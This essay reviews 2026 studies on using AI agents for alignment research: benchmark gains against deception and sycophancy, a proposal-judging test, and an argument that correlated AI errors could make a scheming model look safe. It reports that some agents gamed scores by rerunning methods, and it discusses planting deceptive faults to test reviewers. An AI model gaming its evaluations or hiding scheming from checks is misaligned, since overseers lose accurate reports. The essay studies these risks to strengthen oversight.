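*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did benchmark work largely by themselves. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

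Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read each other's results but not the test questions, and the rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers.

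The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

**share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)**

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to 1.00. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by fixing only the easiest part.

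A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check was loose, because a drop counted only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. The instruction-following score fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Some of the safety gains may therefore have made the model less useful, but the check was too coarse to confirm this.

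Chen and colleagues tested whether the improvements would generalize by using, for each failure, another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The trained models also behaved better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI model generates new scenarios and questions another over several turns. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the result did not generalize when agents worked on only one benchmark for a failure.

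The comparison with people is of limited use. Twenty-eight researchers, averaging 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety, had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents tested about 150 methods per failure. Even if all 150 were equally good, a random error of about 3 points in each score would make the top-scoring one look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison either.

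In a fairer test of the researchers' contribution, the agents started from a human idea in 30 new runs. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents had little need for an expert to choose their starting point on problems with good benchmarks.

The main results count the hours of search but not the hours people spent checking, so they can't show how much time was saved overall. Some of the checking time is easy to estimate. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its test items and 25 model responses. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, that is 2,000 to 3,000 texts, or 33 to 50 hours at a minute each. The researchers can reuse the benchmarks, so the average reading time per run falls with each later run.

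Reading the methods takes little time by comparison if people read only the winners. At 15 minutes each, the agents' 1,601 write-ups would take about 400 hours to read, but the ten winning ones would take two and a half. Benchmarks save time here much as proof checkers do, by rejecting failed attempts before anyone reads them. Like a specification, a benchmark can be wrong, so someone still has to check that it matches what people want.

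An agent can also score well on a benchmark by luck. An automated check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a higher score. None of the 39 attempts is among the reported results.

### Choosing between research proposals

Much alignment research has no benchmark, and someone has to decide which of it is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models make the same choices as experienced safety researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

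To build the test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experiments. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. When they scored alone, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had given scores at least two points apart. The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases, and most choices between proposals are probably harder.

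Baig and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

A test with 92 pairs is noisy, however. The standard error of a 60% score is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 92) = 0.051

Fable 5's score of 60% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%, or two standard errors either side. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 is at the top of that range. It was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring 60% or more would have been over one in three. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% with more time to reason, which is some evidence that its score was not just luck.

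The real uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some used up to ten times. If the pairs contain as much information as 46 independent ones, the interval around 60% widens to about 46% to 74%. The human figure is uncertain too. If we treat the pairs as independent, the 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers could be from about 4 to 30 points.

Part of the gap seems to come from models misunderstanding the task. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in answer to a question, but the instructions said not to give much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Models gave this too much weight anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and its overall agreement rate come from the same runs, it agreed on only about 4 of the other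 18 pairs, far fewer than it would have by guessing. A model with good judgement could score below chance like this if it applied the wrong criterion.

The researchers' choices are also an imperfect standard for scoring a judge. If each researcher picks the better proposal about 87% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two researchers would agree 77% of the time, and even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of their choices. If the researchers share a mistaken belief, their agreement is even weaker evidence of who is right. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that raters had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models could not search the web.

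Even this imperfect key took 90 hours of expert time, or roughly one hour for each pair in the final test. Four researchers assessed each of the 45 groups of three proposals, each spending about 18 minutes alone and 12 in discussion per group.

Models also trail people at writing proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with papers that researchers in the same fields published later. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. A hurried reviewer could easily overrate such proposals, because good presentation is easier to notice than a weak plan.

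### Why nobody might notice the errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that automated alignment research could lead a company to believe that a dangerous model is safe. This could happen even if the AIs doing the research don't deliberately sabotage it.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of models, each of which helps people study the next. Before releasing each one, the company needs an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). A reassuring estimate is useful only if it is accurate.

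Their argument starts from the claim that such an assessment involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is unreliable. Because nobody can safely give a very capable model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, researchers study weaker models, honesty tests and signals inside the model, and then have to judge how much these reveal about the model they care about. The low initial agreement in TASTE supports their claim, although predicting whether a project will succeed is probably harder than judging its finished results.

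Bowkis and colleagues next argue that AI makes unfamiliar kinds of error. Reviewers know from experience where their colleagues tend to go wrong, but an AI may make mistakes that no colleague would. For example, an AI might give a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Anyone who noticed could fix this in seconds, but few reviewers would think to check. Later AI research might also rely on arguments that people cannot follow. This premise is plausible, but the paper supports it with examples and does not measure whether reviewers miss more AI errors than human ones.

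The next premise concerns optimization towards approval. If developers train an AI on human ratings, it learns to avoid the errors that raters notice, and those that remain are mostly ones they overlook. Take 100 research results in which reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones:

| | Before training | Training removes obvious errors | Training also doubles subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
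| Obvious errors | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtle errors | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 23% | 17% |
| Errors that escape | 6.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

In both cases reviewers catch a much smaller share of errors, as Bowkis and colleagues predict. But in the middle column the research has become more reliable, because fewer errors escape. The danger depends on whether training creates new subtle errors, for instance by rewarding conclusions that sound convincing. To find out, researchers would have to count the errors that escape, because the catch rate falls in both cases.

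The argument also assumes that alignment researchers may not get a chance to correct a mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments eventually proved them wrong. But a company that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake. This matters most if the first clear sign of a problem is a disaster. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch.

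### Three checks with the same blind spot

Combining studies in a safety assessment can produce far too much confidence if the studies could all be wrong for the same reason, even if every study is sound on its own terms.

Suppose a company uses three checks and each misses 10% of serious errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss the same one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the checks are identical, they all miss the same errors, so the joint miss rate is 10%. Most real cases lie in between. The table assumes that some errors are invisible to all three checks and that the checks miss the rest independently:

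| Errors invisible to all three checks | Each check misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the checks share a blind spot covering 1% of errors, together they miss about eleven times as many errors as they seem to. Adding more checks with the same blind spot hardly helps, because the joint miss rate can't fall below 1%.

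Whether checks are independent can greatly affect a safety assessment. Suppose a model is estimated to have a 20% chance of a serious flaw before testing, and each check clears every sound model and 10% of flawed ones. If the model passes three independent checks, the chance of a flaw falls to about one in 4,000. If the checks are identical, it falls only to one in 41, even though the company has the same three favourable reports.

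Bowkis and colleagues list several reasons why AI research might be more correlated than human research. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may repeat the same mistake in a hundred studies. Different studies may also rely on one theory. If ten papers assume the same wrong account of how models acquire their behaviour, all ten may reach wrong conclusions. Human researchers share assumptions too, but a company can hire people who trained in different places.

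In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a blind spot common to Claude models could affect several parts of the evidence at once. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and also checked the code for rule-breaking, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 both asked the questions and judged the answers in the Petri tests. The results may still be right, and some of the benchmarks used fixed rules instead of an AI judge.

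Comparing checks two at a time is not enough to rule out a shared blind spot. Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of errors and each pair jointly misses 1%, as expected if they were independent. The third check could still miss every error that the other two both miss. All three would then jointly miss 1% of errors, ten times the 0.1% expected under independence.

A company could directly measure how often errors pass every check by planting errors and counting those that get through. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted errors, with none getting through. The result would apply only to the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant.

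### Replies to the argument

The most practical response to hard-to-check results is to start with the problems that people can measure. Deception and sycophancy are real failures, and Chen and colleagues reduced them on tests that the agents had never seen. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that handing such work to AI frees people to study how AI might fail, design new measures and interpret surprising results. If a safety team spends 60% of its hours on measurable work and AI takes over all of it, the team can spend two and a half times as long on the rest.

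This gain would be valuable even if AI never learned to judge a safety assessment. But it depends on people using the extra hours for judgement rather than for reviewing the larger volume of results that AI produces. frmsaul also accepts that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving. A team making rapid progress on ten benchmarks may be tempted to put off a problem that has no benchmark.

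Another reply is that people can improve oversight step by step, using each model to help check one that is only slightly more capable, so they do not have to check a superhuman system with today's methods. They can also split a hard question into parts. A reviewer who cannot say whether a model is safe may be able to say whether one experiment supports one claim. Bowkis and colleagues agree that splitting is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But they object that some parts will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods do not cover how to combine parts whose errors are correlated.

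Carlsmith is more hopeful about this route. Automated experiments could help researchers learn how training on questions with known answers carries over to questions without known answers. If they understood this well enough, they could have some confidence in an AI's conceptual work without checking every conclusion. The steps have to be very reliable, though. If each assessment independently has a 1% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such error over ten releases is nearly 10%.

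The strongest objection to the argument is that human research also contains undetected errors. Researchers across whole fields have believed things that turned out to be false, and TASTE's researchers often disagreed because one of them had misread a proposal. Bowkis and colleagues concede the general point, so their case depends on AI errors being harder to find, or more correlated, than those of people doing the same work. They give reasons to expect this but don't measure it.

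A fair comparison would also set AI-assisted research against human research done under the same deadline. If a company will release its next model in six months regardless, the alternative to AI help may be fewer experiments and a hurried assessment. Research done by AI is also easier to check in some ways. Chen and colleagues kept complete records of what their agents did, and each method was described in writing before its result was known. Researchers can also give the same AI thousands of test cases with planted errors, far more than a human colleague would tolerate.

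These replies make a good case for using AI in alignment research now, especially on measurable problems. They make a weaker case for letting AI write the final safety assessment, because the step-by-step approach still lacks a tested way to combine correlated evidence.

### A trial of net uplift in alignment research

A trial could measure how much AI helps people judge safety evidence, as long as the organizers know the right answers. They could train a fault, such as a tendency to deceive users about one subject, into some models but not others. Researchers would examine each model and estimate the probability that it has the fault. Each researcher would examine some models with AI and some without, assigned at random.

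The organizers would record all the time people spend, including time checking the AI's work, and count both the faulty models that researchers clear and the sound ones they reject. Suppose an examination takes 20 hours without AI and 8 with it, but the share of faulty models that researchers wrongly clear rises from 10% to 15%. If half the models are faulty, AI saves 12 hours per case and adds 0.025 wrong clearances. Using AI breaks even if one wrong clearance is as bad as losing 12 ÷ 0.025 = 480 hours, or 12 weeks of one person's work. That trade might be acceptable for a small research model, but hardly for one that millions of people will use.

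Such a trial would take about 19 years of one person's time. Detecting that rise reliably requires about 685 faulty models and as many sound ones in each group, at an average of 14 hours per case. A trial that looked only for a doubling of wrong clearances, from 10% to 20%, would take between five and six years.

The organizers also need to score the researchers' probabilities, because the argument is about overconfidence. One option is to use the squared difference between the estimate and the truth. A researcher who gives a faulty model a 1% chance of being faulty gets a penalty of 0.98, while one who says 30% gets 0.49. To test for correlated errors, the organizers could give some teams three checks based on one AI model and other teams three based on models from different companies, then compare how many faults all three checks miss.

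Planted faults test only one kind of judgement, so the trial should also include real research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects whose results were published after the AI's training data ended. Teams would see the evidence available partway through a project and predict the results of the remaining experiments. The AI may still have seen an early version of the paper. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* proposes checking this by giving the AI only the paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as many details as possible.

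Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having non-experts use AI on questions that experts can answer. This would imitate a future in which people supervise systems that know more than they do. If the non-experts became faster but accepted more wrong answers, that would be a warning about relying on the same form of oversight for more capable models.

There is no known answer key for the most important judgement, which is whether evidence from existing models shows that a more capable one will be safe. The organizers can plant only faults they understand, in models they can already test. A new model may fail in a way nobody has thought of, and experts who all agree that it is safe could be wrong.
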